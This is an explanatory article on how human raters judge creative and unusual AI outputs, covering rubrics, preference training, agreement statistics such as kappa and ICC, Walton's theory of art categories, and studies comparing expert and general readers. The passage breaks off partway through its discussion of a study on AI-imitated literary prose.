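# How human raters judge creative and unusual AI outputs by criteria that fit the task

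## What raters are asked to judge and where a checklist fails

In human evaluation of AI, people called raters read a model's outputs and judge how good they are. An output is whatever the model produces in answer to a prompt, such as a poem, joke, legal memo or research idea. For many outputs, a rater needs only a checklist, a fixed list of yes-or-no requirements applied to every output. Surge AI, a data-labelling firm, uses the example of an eight-line poem about the moon to show how little a checklist can establish. Its checklist has three questions: is it a poem, does it have eight lines, and is it about the moon?

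Suppose a user asks for an eight-line rhyming poem about the moon, and raters check only its length, rhyme and subject. A poem that rhymes "night" with "bright" and observes that the moon is round would get a perfect score, and so would one that leaves its reader thinking differently about distance or loneliness. These checks are useful, since a user who asked for eight lines and got twenty has a fair complaint. But they measure only whether the poem follows the prompt, and they leave out most of what people read poems for: originality, emotional weight, rhythm, imagery and surprise.

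Adding items to the checklist, such as one for metaphors, does not help much. Another of Surge AI's tests asked for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model opened with four metaphors in five sentences, which the expert judge found "excessive to the point of parody". A checklist item for metaphors would have rewarded that excess. A better rubric for the moon poem would have to describe what a good image does, which is harder than requiring a certain number of images.

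### Who rates, and what they see

Contractors do much of this work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI hires hundreds of them to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's past requests. The contractor then writes down what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of replies. This order is sensible because it makes the rater settle what the task is before judging the replies. One of the project's guides asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so the rater must decide how much warmth each request calls for.

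Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's report that thousands of people rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic, and that one of them had ten minutes for each task. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that this workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent holders of advanced degrees. Longreads (2026) carries the account of one such writer, a screenwriter who typed out scoring criteria for AI training projects and won and lost places on seven of them between February and April 2026.

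For Hemingway-bench, which ranks models by the quality of their writing, Surge AI had professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors compare outputs without knowing which model had written which. On public leaderboards, by contrast, any visitor can vote for one of two answers. Surge AI claims that these visitors often spend only a few seconds on a vote and reward confident prose and tidy formatting. The firm sells expert ratings, so it has a reason to criticize free ones, but a few seconds is too little time to catch a continuity error, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair.

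### Where the ratings go

Developers use some ratings only for measurement. Engadget's December 2024 article *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports Google's position that its contractors' ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. Developers also use ratings this way to compare models, as in the Hemingway-bench ranking, where rating errors can put the wrong model first.

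Developers use other ratings in training, where an error can have a larger effect. The developer shows raters two or more outputs for one prompt and records which they prefer. It uses many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to outputs that raters would be likely to prefer. It then adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the recorded preferences. With either method, a rater who picks the duller poem because it scans more easily affects training as much as a rater who picks the better one for a good reason.

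In reporting summarised by International Business Times, one AI trainer said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Random choices by careless raters add noise to the data without pushing it in any direction. But a bias that many conscientious raters share does not cancel out, however many of them a company hires.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether a bias of this sort could help explain why AI models overuse certain words. They had two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before training on human preferences and one from after, continue 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. They then built 30 pairs of abstracts, matched as closely as they could for length and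 content, with one abstract in each pair containing more of the words that the later version used more often. They asked 400 people to choose between them, recruiting in the Global South because technology companies often find their raters there, and excluded nearly half, mostly for inattention or haste. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

Nobody checking one rater's work would notice a preference that slight. Juzek and Ward suggest that training at scale turned it into a conspicuous habit of the model. This is an inference, because they did not train a model on their participants' choices, they studied only one model family, and the two Llama versions differ in more than preference training. In the pairs where the word "nuanced" appeared, however, participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time,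 possibly because the word had begun to stand out.

Whether the general preference is a mistake depends on whose taste the model should follow. But one explanation Juzek and Ward consider is that raters who skim unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. That would be a mistake, because the raters would be judging vocabulary instead of the abstract. Typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar text when quality is equal, could also reach a model through raters' judgments.

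### Novelty and appropriateness

A rater judging a moon poem can start from a definition of creativity used in psychology. *Componential Theory of Creativity* (Amabile, 2012) defines creative work as a response to an open-ended task that is both novel and appropriate. Novelty is how far an output departs from what is usual for its kind. Appropriateness is how well it serves the task, which for Amabile can mean being valuable, correct, feasible or otherwise fitting to a goal. Nonsense may be novel, but few people would call it creative. Amabile adds that a thing is ultimately creative to the extent that people familiar with the field see it as creative. On this view, human judgment is part of the definition, so there is no better measure to check it against.

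The definition has lasted. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, a preprint, still take it as the accepted one, and ask how to turn it into a score. Adding the two parts together will not do, because an aeroplane made of cinderblocks could then earn a respectable total on originality alone. They multiply instead:

C = Uᵅ × Oᵝ, with α + β = 1

Here C is creativity, U is utility (their word for appropriateness) and O is originality, each between 0 and 1, and α and β are the weights. If either U or O is zero, C is zero. A poem with originality 0.9 and utility 0.1 has a plain average of 0.5, the same as a poem that scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, the formula gives the first poem 0.3 and the second 0.5.

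The weights can be set to fit the task. The same lopsided poem scores 0.19 with 0.7 of the weight on utility and 0.47 with 0.7 on originality. Kim and Runco expect the right weights to differ between fields and cultures, but they offer no ratings to show what the weights should be in any particular case, so the formula is best read as a description of how the two parts combine. Other parts can be added. Some scholars count surprise as a third, and Runco has proposed the author's intention. Anyone who includes intention and believes machines have none must give every AI poem a zero, which may be a defensible view of creativity but can't help decide which of two models writes the better poem.

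A rater can sometimes guess from the text alone whether it is novel, but can't judge whether it is appropriate without knowing its purpose. One of Surge AI's judges read a model's thank-you message to the staff of a child's school, written to go with a gift of coffee. It expressed the hope that the coffee would warm the staff's fingers as their kindness had warmed the family's hearts. The judge thought such layered metaphors might suit an award acceptance speech but found them awkward here. They were awkward only because they were too grand for the occasion.

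### Category, criterion and standard

The judge of the thank-you message had put it in the category of casual notes. A category is the kind of work a rater takes an output to be, and each category has a standard, which is the set of criteria and expectations for that kind of work. The standard for a casual note includes brevity and plain warmth, while the standard for an award speech allows ornament.

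A criterion is one quality that a rater looks for, such as humour. Raters can apply different standards to the same criterion. One of Surge AI's judges praised a story about a man who helps an elderly neighbour search for her lost cat. The judge liked its small, self-conscious comedy, which never tries to get a laugh. Another judge praised a script for a grocery-delivery commercial in which one character asks for a chip and is told, "No. Get your own app." Both outputs did well on humour, but both would have failed if their jokes had been swapped.

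A rubric is a set of written criteria with guidance on how to score them. A rubric for bedtime stories might give humour a 1 if the jokes would puzzle a small child and a 5 if the child would ask to hear the page again. A holistic rating is one judgement of the whole output, such as seven out of ten for a bedtime story, rather than a combination of separate scores. In a pairwise comparison, the rater decides which of two outputs is better. An evaluation can use all three methods. Surge AI's judges made more than 5,000 pairwise comparisons, and in each they also gave both outputs a holistic rating and scored eight criteria, including coherence, truthfulness, verbosity and humour.

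Even a plain factual output can divide raters who hold different standards. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Both reviewers have read the answer properly, and they will keep disagreeing until someone decides what it was meant to help the citizen do.

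### Measuring agreement

When several people rate the same outputs, researchers can report an agreement statistic, which measures how much the raters agree, usually after correcting for chance. Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long-form text generation, more than half of which did not report whether their raters agreed.

The correction for chance is easiest to see in Cohen's kappa, which in its basic form compares two raters who sort outputs into classes. Imagine that two raters each pass or fail the same 100 moon poems. Each passes 50, and they give the same verdict on 70. That sounds like decent agreement, but two people tossing coins would both pass a quarter of the poems and both fail another quarter, and so would agree on about 50. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

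κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Correcting for chance lowers the score most when nearly everything passes. If each rater passes 90 of the 100 poems and they agree on 84, chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so kappa is 0.11.

Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction, works with any number of raters and several kinds of scale, and can be used when some ratings are missing. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores, and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters and noise. Kendall's W measures how similarly several raters rank the same outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

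*Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters agreed more about creativity when they knew the task. Three people compared the creativity of 400 pairs of texts, mostly Chinese, with no prompt attached. One pair was "Your neighbor's alarm" and "Invest in the Future". The ICC was 0.59. When the raters saw a shared prompt and two answers to it, the ICC rose to 0.75. For example, "Your neighbor's alarm" makes sense as a joke once the rater sees that it answers "What else wakes you up besides an alarm?" Some of the rise may have come simply from two answers to one question being easier to compare than two unrelated sentences, but the result still fits the point about appropriateness.

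An ICC also depends on whether it describes one rater or the average of a panel. For their main test set, Cao and colleagues had 30 people score responses on a four-point scale, and report an ICC of 0.92 for the averaged scores. If all 30 scored every response, the usual conversion gives an ICC of about 0.28 for a single rater, so one person's score would be a poor guide to the panel's steady average.

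High agreement does not show that the raters used the right standard. Measurement specialists separate reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is measuring the correct thing. Hindustan Times points out that five reviewers with the same misunderstanding will agree closely. In an extreme case, suppose two raters apply the three-question checklist to 100 poems about the moon, half of which have the wrong number of lines. Both raters can count, so they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1.00. Two poets who read the same poems for imagery and rhythm might reach a kappa of only 0.40, but a developer who wanted better poems would still learn more from them.

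## Deciding what kind of text an output is

Before judging an output, a rater has to decide what kind of text it is. A rater who mistakes a parody for a sincere poem will mark its clumsy rhymes as faults, and a closer reading may only turn up more of them. The philosopher Kendall Walton gave the classic account of why this matters in "Categories of Art" (1970), a paper about paintings and music. He argued that whether people perceive a work as serene or tense depends on the category in which they perceive it, and that some categories are correct for a work and others are not. Walton agreed with the formalists, who dominated criticism at the time, that people perceive these qualities in the work itself, but he rejected their view that examining the work alone is enough to discover them.

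### Standard, variable and contra-standard features

Walton sorted the features of a work into three groups, which *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?* (Savčić, 2025) explains with Walton's examples. A standard feature is one a work needs to belong to a category, such as the flat surface of a painting. A variable feature, such as the colours in a painting, has no bearing on whether the work belongs. A contra-standard feature tends to disqualify the work. For instance, if an object stuck out of the canvas, people might doubt that they were looking at a painting.

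The same feature can be standard for one category and variable for another. Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints Walton's example of an imaginary society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas. All guernicas have the colours and shapes of Picasso's "Guernica", but their surfaces jut out from the wall like relief maps, some in gentle hills and others in jagged points. People in this society would see Picasso's own picture as a perfectly flat guernica, and they would notice its flatness rather than its figures, which every guernica shares. The picture seems violent to anyone used to paintings, but to them it would seem "cold, stark, lifeless, or serene and restful", or perhaps just dull.

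Texts have standard and variable features too. Line breaks are standard for a poem and contra-standard for a legal memo. A bouncing rhythm is standard for a limerick, so a reader hardly notices it and focuses on the joke, but the same rhythm would be appalling in a condolence note.

Walton was cautious about literature, since people don't perceive the wit of a novel quite as they perceive the colours of a painting. Stacie Friend takes up the problem in Cavedon-Taylor's symposium *"Categories of Art" at 50* (2020). She argues that readers can't give equal attention to every word, and that the category they have in mind leads them to notice some features and pass over others. Her example is a passage from Simon Schama's *Rough Crossings*, a work of history, in which Granville Sharp's conscience revolts at having supplied bayonets and grenades for use against the Americans. Readers who take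 the passage for history will find it striking that the author describes Sharp's thoughts, while those who take it for a novel won't wonder how the author knows them.

Nick Zangwill, whose objection Savčić discusses, disputes part of Walton's argument. He holds that the liveliness of abstract works, at least, doesn't depend on how people categorize them. On his view, people use the category only to decide what to compare a work with. For example, a Minoan seal can be dynamic for a Minoan seal even though Mycenaean seals are generally more dynamic. Savčić replies that this would require a single scale of liveliness for all works, which seems implausible. The dispute makes little difference to a rater, because even if Zangwill is right, a condolence note's score of four out of five for liveliness means little until someone says whether it is being compared with other condolence notes or with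 advertisements.

### Which category is correct

Walton gave four considerations for deciding whether a category is the correct one, which Savčić lists:

1. The work has many features that are standard for the category.
2. The work is better, or more pleasing, when people perceive it in that category.
3. The artist intended or expected people to perceive it that way.
4. The society in which the artist made the work recognised the category.

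These usually give the same result, because artists tend to work in categories that their society recognises. When they conflict, there may be no correct way to classify the work. Giacometti's thin metal figures look frail and emaciated to someone who sees them simply as sculptures of people. Someone who sees them as thin metal sculptures takes the thinness for granted and notices the expressive positions of the limbs. Walton thought there was probably no way to decide which view is correct, because it is unclear whether Giacometti's society recognised thin metal sculptures as a category.

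Daniel Nathan objected that the first consideration is normally enough, and that critics can decide a work's category without asking what the artist intended. Walton replied that features alone would let in countless absurd categories. A piece by Stravinsky fits perfectly into the category of works whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds, but nobody should listen to it that way.

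The artist's intention is the item on this list that is hard to apply when the work comes from an AI model. Savčić applies the list to AICAN, an image generator whose designers trained it to avoid established styles. Its pictures have no artist's intention behind them and belong to no recognised category, so Savčić concludes that nothing determines which way of judging them is correct. The argument applies only to images that no human artist has modified.

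Most outputs that raters see are easier to categorize because a user asked for them. If the user asked for a condolence note, the request supplies an intention, and condolence notes are a well-established kind of text. The rater can therefore settle the category without deciding whether a language model intends anything. If the request is as vague as "something about the moon", the category is still open, and the rater has to rely on the features of the output.

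A rater who knows what kind of text an output is may still be unable to judge it well. Walton wrote that a person "cannot merely decide to respond appropriately to a work" after learning what kind of work it is. In the anniversary symposium, Madeleine Ransom develops his suggestion that people learn to respond appropriately through exposure to many examples. A rater who has never read a villanelle, a nineteen-line poem in which two lines recur, may find the repetition tedious even after someone explains the rule, so it would help to show raters several good villanelles before they score any. Ransom adds that a narrow set of examples can skew judgement, so it would also help to choose villanelles that differ from one another.

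### A procedure for raters

In *Categorizing Art*, Kiyohiro Sen proposes that genres are clusters of rules that regulate how people respond to works. This is a convenient way for raters to think about categories, since a rater who calls an output a parody then knows to identify its target and check how well the output captures the target's habits.

A rater can follow most of these instructions using only the prompt, before reading any output, by writing down the text's purpose, its audience, its form, and any departures from the usual standard that the user has invited. Suppose a user asks for a toast for a sister's wedding that makes fun of her cooking. The purpose is to celebrate the sister, the audience is a room of guests that probably includes her grandparents, and the form is a speech of a few minutes. The user has invited teasing, but only about the cooking. An output that also jokes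 about her former boyfriends has gone beyond the invitation, even if the jokes are good. The rater should also note whether the user wants a finished piece or rough ideas, because the criteria can change between stages of creative work.

When something in the output then looks wrong, the rater asks whether it would be a fault in a good human example of the same kind. Sentence fragments are normal in a good text message but would be a fault in a grant application. The example has to be good because many human wedding toasts are too long, and that doesn't excuse a twelve-minute output. It has to be human because a rater who pictures what a person would write is less likely to make allowances for a machine, or to penalize it for something nobody would mind in a person's work.

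Some outputs belong to two categories, and the rater can apply the standards of both. Friend points out that *Gulliver's Travels* is both a fantasy adventure and a political satire. When candidates for office in Lilliput compete by dancing on a rope, readers can rightly take the contest as an exotic custom in the adventure and as a joke about politicians in the satire.

Other outputs could fit more than one category. Suppose a user asks for a poem for their boss's retirement party, and the output teases the boss about golf for six verses. It might deserve a two out of five as an affectionate tribute and a four as a roast. If the prompt doesn't say which the user wanted, the rater should report both scores. An average of three would be wrong for either category, and a developer who saw only that number would conclude that the output was mediocre when the problem was an ambiguous request.

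Google asks the people who rate its search results to judge a page by its purpose. SEO Site Checkup's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines* quotes an older edition of Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, which tells raters to "Consider the purpose and the topic of the page" and then to ask what harm it might do. A page should receive a Low rating if it lacks the expertise, authority and trustworthiness appropriate to its purpose, even if it has a good reputation. Raters therefore have to decide what a page is for before they can apply this rule.

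Google strengthened the point in 2022 by clarifying that the kind and level of expertise a page needs depend on its purpose, and that bad pages can occur on any type of website, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022). The latest edition, which Google described as a minor update, is 182 pages long and dates from 11 September 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026) reports that this edition was still current in April 2026.

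These guidelines concern web pages, so they offer little precedent for rating AI outputs beyond the order in which raters work. An AI output gets its purpose from the person who requested it, not from a publisher as a web page does. Trustworthiness also matters much more in a search result than in comic verse.

### The boastful leaf

Suppose a user types "explain photosynthesis as told by a boastful leaf". The output should be both an explanation and a comic monologue, so two categories apply together. The user has invited boasting, which normally involves saying things that aren't true, and the rater must work out which falsehoods the boasting excuses.

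| Line in the output | Judgement |
|---|---|
| "I invented sunlight." | A joke. The user asked for boasts, and nobody will believe this one. |
| "I take carbon dioxide and water, add light, and make sugar. The oxygen you're breathing? My leftovers." | Correct, and still in the leaf's voice. |
| "I turn oxygen into sugar." | A fault. The leaf has the wrong gas, and the error isn't funny. |
| "The roots contribute nothing." | Depends on the audience. |
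| "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert light energy into chemical energy." | Accurate, but the leaf has turned into a textbook. |

A rater who applies only the standard for explanations will mark down the joke in the first line, and one who applies only the standard for comedy will accept the error in the third. Raters can tell the two apart by asking what the intended reader would come away believing. No student would believe that a leaf invented sunlight, but one might well believe that plants make sugar from oxygen and repeat it in an exam.

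The line about the roots is harder to judge. It is false, because roots supply the water, but an adult will probably read it as a vain leaf belittling its colleagues. A nine-year-old meeting photosynthesis for the first time may conclude that roots do nothing. If the prompt doesn't give the reader's age, the rater can score the line for each audience, as with the retirement poem. A better output would have the leaf complain that the roots never stop talking about their water, which keeps the vanity and gets the biology right.

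### Judging everything as formal prose

Many people learned to judge writing at school, where clear organization and complete sentences earned good marks. They may apply that standard to texts it doesn't fit. Surge AI reports a case from Hemingway-bench in which a machine judge, rather than a human, made this mistake.

Surge AI chose professional writers as judges. Over hundreds of tasks on its platform, they had scored well both for their own writing and for evaluating other people's. The prompts range from everyday requests, such as an email to a landlord, to difficult exercises, such as imitating the 1950s Beat poets. The judges also explained their choices in writing.

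One user, a distraught mother who plainly wanted to vent, asked for a text message to send to her partner. One model's reply looked like an FAQ page. It needlessly explained who Mark was ("Mark (your friend)") and promised the partner plenty of time with the children, although the mother had said she was leaving them with him. The human judge found the reply too formal and lacking in emotional intelligence, and much preferred the other model's.

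Surge AI also ran the pair through the automated grader of EQ-Bench, a rival leaderboard that uses a version of Anthropic's Claude to score creative writing. The grader chose the FAQ for its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", which would be good reasons to prefer an essay. Surge AI says this grader agreed with its expert writers as little as 43% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The firm sells human ratings and picked the examples, so this is probably the least flattering figure available. But anyone can check the text-message case by reading the grader's reasons, and a person who marks essays for a living could easily make the same mistake.

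People may sometimes judge a text by standards that don't fit its purpose. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) compared people's ratings of questionnaire answers written by humans and by an AI model. The ratings did not differ in six of ten pairs. In three pairs, people rated the AI text higher, and the human text in those pairs was informal, with typos and incomplete sentences. Typos are small faults in almost any text, but an incomplete sentence can still tell a researcher what the respondent thinks, which is the purpose of a questionnaire answer. Some of the preference may therefore have come from judging the answers as formal writing.

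A model can also make this mistake when it writes. Surge AI's judge found the thank-you message to the school staff too ornate for the occasion. It even included the hope that steam from the coffee would fog their glasses as their compassion had blurred the family's fears. A rater who scored only its imagery might be impressed by how much there is.

### Difficult poems and easy ones

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh ran the best-known study of how ordinary readers respond to AI poems, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. According to eWeek, they took five poems from each of ten well-known English-language poets and had ChatGPT 3.5 write imitations.

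In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems in random order and guessed whether a human or an AI had written them, according to Springer Nature's press release *Artificial Intelligence*. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) reports that they did slightly worse than chance. This means they were a little more likely to attribute the AI's poems to a human.

In the second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, emotion, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery divided them at random into three groups, according to Nature Asia. They told one group that humans had written the poems, told another that an AI had, and told the third nothing. The group told that the poems were by an AI rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than the group told that they were by humans, regardless of who had written them. The group told nothing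 rated the AI poems more favourably than the human poets' poems.

Porter and Machery suggest that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence, which they took as a sign of AI. The AI imitations were plainer and easier to understand. Since readers expected to prefer human poetry, they assumed that the poems they enjoyed were the human ones. If this is right, the readers applied the wrong standard. Difficulty is typical of poems by T. S. Eliot, one of the poets in the study, and a reader who counts it as a defect is judging them by a standard that suits greeting card verse.

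In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, a poetry professor offers a simpler explanation, that the preference may be a matter of taste. A person can understand Eliot and still prefer something plainer without being mistaken. The main results fit this explanation just as well. People who like accessible poems would rate the imitations higher, and if they also expected human poems to be the likeable ones, that alone would make them guess wrongly about who wrote each poem. The lower ratings for supposed AI poems show that people's beliefs about an author affected their judgement, but not that they misunderstood difficult verse. The claim about incoherence is therefore plausible, but the experiments do not establish it.

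An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking readers to say in their own words what each poem is about before they rate it. If the preference for AI poems was weaker among readers who understood the human poets' work, misreading would be part of the cause. If it stayed the same, taste would be the better explanation. Giving readers a short introduction to each poet would be a weaker test because, according to Ransom, people need to read several poems before they can read the next one properly.

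Whichever explanation is right, the ratings don't show that ChatGPT was better than Eliot at writing in Eliot's style. PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* points out that the AI poems were imitations of the poets' styles. An easy, pleasant poem might score well as a poem but badly as an imitation of Eliot, and the participants rated the AI poems only as poems. The participants were also general readers, and trained readers might have scored the same poems differently.

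ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations out of date, so the study is a poor guide to how readers would receive a current model's poems. A later study, *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), found that people also preferred unlabelled AI artworks to similar human paintings. That does not show that the same is true of poems, because readers have to understand a poem's words before they can find much to like or dislike in it.

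At first, a story by the model Kimi 2.5 "didn't make sense" to one of Surge AI's judges. In the third paragraph "the mental fog began to clear", and the judge ended up preferring the story for its originality over a rival full of predictable details. A rater in a hurry might have marked it as incoherent after two paragraphs. It is safer to score coherence after reading the whole text, when the rater can tell whether a strange opening worked.

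### Excusing every fault as deliberate

A rater who has learned to be patient with strange texts can become too patient, because almost any defect looks clever if the rater chooses the right category for it. The rater can excuse flat dialogue as deadpan or a plot hole as surrealism. When the character in the diner booth falls off a chair, a rater determined to admire the story could explain the inconsistency as a portrayal of unstable memory.

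Walton saw this problem in his own second consideration, that a work should look better in its correct category. As Savčić recounts, he imagined a mediocre work full of clichés. A critic could make it look like a masterpiece by judging it in a category where clichés are variable or contra-standard, so that each one looks like a bold choice. Walton thought the work had obviously not improved and the critic had made a mistake. Even Nathan, who disputed other parts of the theory, agreed that this consideration can't settle the category by itself. He thought people would normally recognise that the work didn't belong in a far-fetched category.

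The user who asked for the overwritten story in the style of Rita Mae Brown had written that they loved Brown and wanted her style. That is a request for a homage, so calling the story a parody doesn't justify its many metaphors. It also wouldn't excuse the other main fault, which is that the story was supposed to be about starting college but ends years later, when the narrator has a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife.

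The notes a rater makes before reading are the best protection here. A rater who has written "sincere short story, admiring imitation" can't quietly change the category after finding a muddled sentence. Raters should still be able to revise their notes, because an output might do something worthwhile that the prompt's writer didn't foresee. Ransom mentions that the first fauvist paintings suffered because critics judged them by the standards of impressionism. But a rater who changes the category should have evidence other than the fault itself. In a deliberately terrible poem, for example, the worst rhyme usually comes at the punchline and everything else is well controlled. If the rhymes fail at random and the story is also hard to follow, the poem is probably bad by accident.

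Walton's cliché-ridden masterpiece is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often real raters are this generous. The risk is probably greatest when raters are praised for open-mindedness or have just learned that they were too harsh on an experimental piece.

### Finding the wrong category in a rater's reasons

A sentence of explanation often shows which standard a rater used, which a score alone doesn't. If a rater writes that a free-verse poem "doesn't rhyme", that a fable is "unrealistic" or that a haiku "needs more detail", the rater has probably put the output in the wrong category. The EQ-Bench grader's explanation showed the same mistake when it credited the FAQ-like text message with "stronger technical writing".

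What raters call an output is also worth checking. Surge AI's judge of the thank-you message called it "a speech", although the task was a casual note. The judge of the mother's text message called both replies letters. Both slips seem harmless, because the judges went on to discuss the actual occasions, a small gift of coffee and an angry person who needed to be understood. But a letter can reasonably be longer and more formal than a text message, so if a judge had marked a reply down for being too brief, the word "letter" would have been a good reason to ask what the judge thought the user wanted.

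The reasons raters give aren't perfect evidence, since people can decide on a score first and explain it afterwards. An evaluator can check by telling the rater what kind of text was intended and asking for a second score. If a rater complains that a haiku lacks detail, then raises the score after learning it is a haiku, they first judged it as some other kind of poem. If the score stays the same, the rater may think it is a bad haiku.

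## Choosing the raters: trained writers or ordinary readers

Two people can agree that an output is a haiku but disagree about whether it is good, because one writes haiku and the other last read one at school. Before recruiting raters, an evaluator therefore has to decide whether to measure the opinions of people who practise the craft or those of the audience the text is for.

Sometimes a model's purpose determines who should rate its outputs. A company that sells greeting cards wants verses its customers will buy, so ordinary readers are the better raters, even if a poet would dislike the verses. A literary magazine that wants a model to improve weak lines needs trained writers who can recognise them. The choice is harder for a developer who wants a model to write better stories, because trained and general readers can give opposite verdicts on the same text.

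### Amabile's technique

The best-known method for measuring the craft's opinion is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Amabile published in 1982. Suppose an evaluator wants to use it on 40 AI poems about the moon. The procedure has six parts:

1. The evaluator recruits judges with experience of poetry, such as poets, editors and teachers of creative writing.
2. The judges work alone and don't discuss the poems with each other or with the evaluator.
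3. Nobody gives them a definition of creativity. Each judge uses their own.
4. They score the poems against one another, and not against the best poems they have ever read. Otherwise all 40 might get the lowest mark.
5. Each judge reads the poems in a different random order, so that no poem always has the luck to follow a dull one.
6. They also score other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the evaluator can check whether "creative" simply meant "polished".

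The evaluator then measures how far the judges agree. If they agree well, the average of their scores becomes each poem's creativity score.

The Consensual Assessment Technique depends on leaving creativity undefined, because if the evaluator supplied a definition, agreement might show only that the judges could follow instructions. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, explains that Amabile needed no explicit criteria because she based the assessment on agreement among people who know the field. The judges may not know why one poem strikes them as more creative than another.

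They may also agree because they all had similar teachers. Cseh and Jeffries critically review the technique in *A scattered CAT* and note its reputation as a "gold standard". Because of the fourth step, the scores apply only within the batch, so the best of 40 feeble poems still gets a high mark. An evaluator who wants to compare this year's model with last year's should put both models' poems in one batch, and could add some human poems to show how good the batch is.

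Experienced judges are scarce and expensive, so psychologists have asked whether untrained people could replace them. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) examined this question using poems in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed the research in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and concluded that novices may be a poor choice. They suggested quasi-experts as a possible compromise. For the moon poems, these might be literature students or keen amateur poets.

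That conclusion depends on treating the experts' standard as the right one and judging other raters by how well they apply it. If the evaluator wants to know which poems ordinary readers like, experts may be poor substitutes for those readers.

### The same passages, judged by both groups

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same texts to trained and general readers. They asked 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage of up to 450 words, a writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

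Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers served as the trained readers, but none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, producing 10,920 judgements.

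For a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers compared these versions' passages with the human ones in the same way.

The results come as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI passage 60 times in 100, its odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the human passage's odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio divides the first number by the second and comes to 2.25. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything above 1 favours the AI. Because each choice counts once for the winner and once against the loser, the ratio is the square of the AI's odds:

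OR = (p / (1 − p))²

When trained readers judged writing quality, the odds ratio for prompted AI text was 0.13. The square root of that ratio, 0.36, is the odds of their choosing the AI passage, which means they chose it about 27% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preferences for human writing as six- to eight-fold, but these readers chose the human passage as better written a little less than three times as often as the AI one.

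| Comparison with human passages | Trained readers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% (OR 0.13) | 57% (OR 1.82) |
| Prompted AI, closeness of style | 28% (OR 0.16) | 51% (OR 1.06) |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 58% (OR 1.87) | 70% (OR 5.42) |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness of style | 74% (OR 8.16) | 80% (OR 16.65) |

When judging the quality of prompted text, the two groups disagreed about whether humans or machines wrote better, and about how the models compared. Trained readers chose Claude's passages 43% of the time and those of GPT-4o and Gemini only 19% of the time. General readers put GPT-4o and Claude almost level, at 62% and 60%, with Gemini at 50%. A developer deciding whether GPT-4o wrote as well as Claude would have got a different answer from each group. The comparison between models is rough, though, because each model's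 passages were paired with different human passages.

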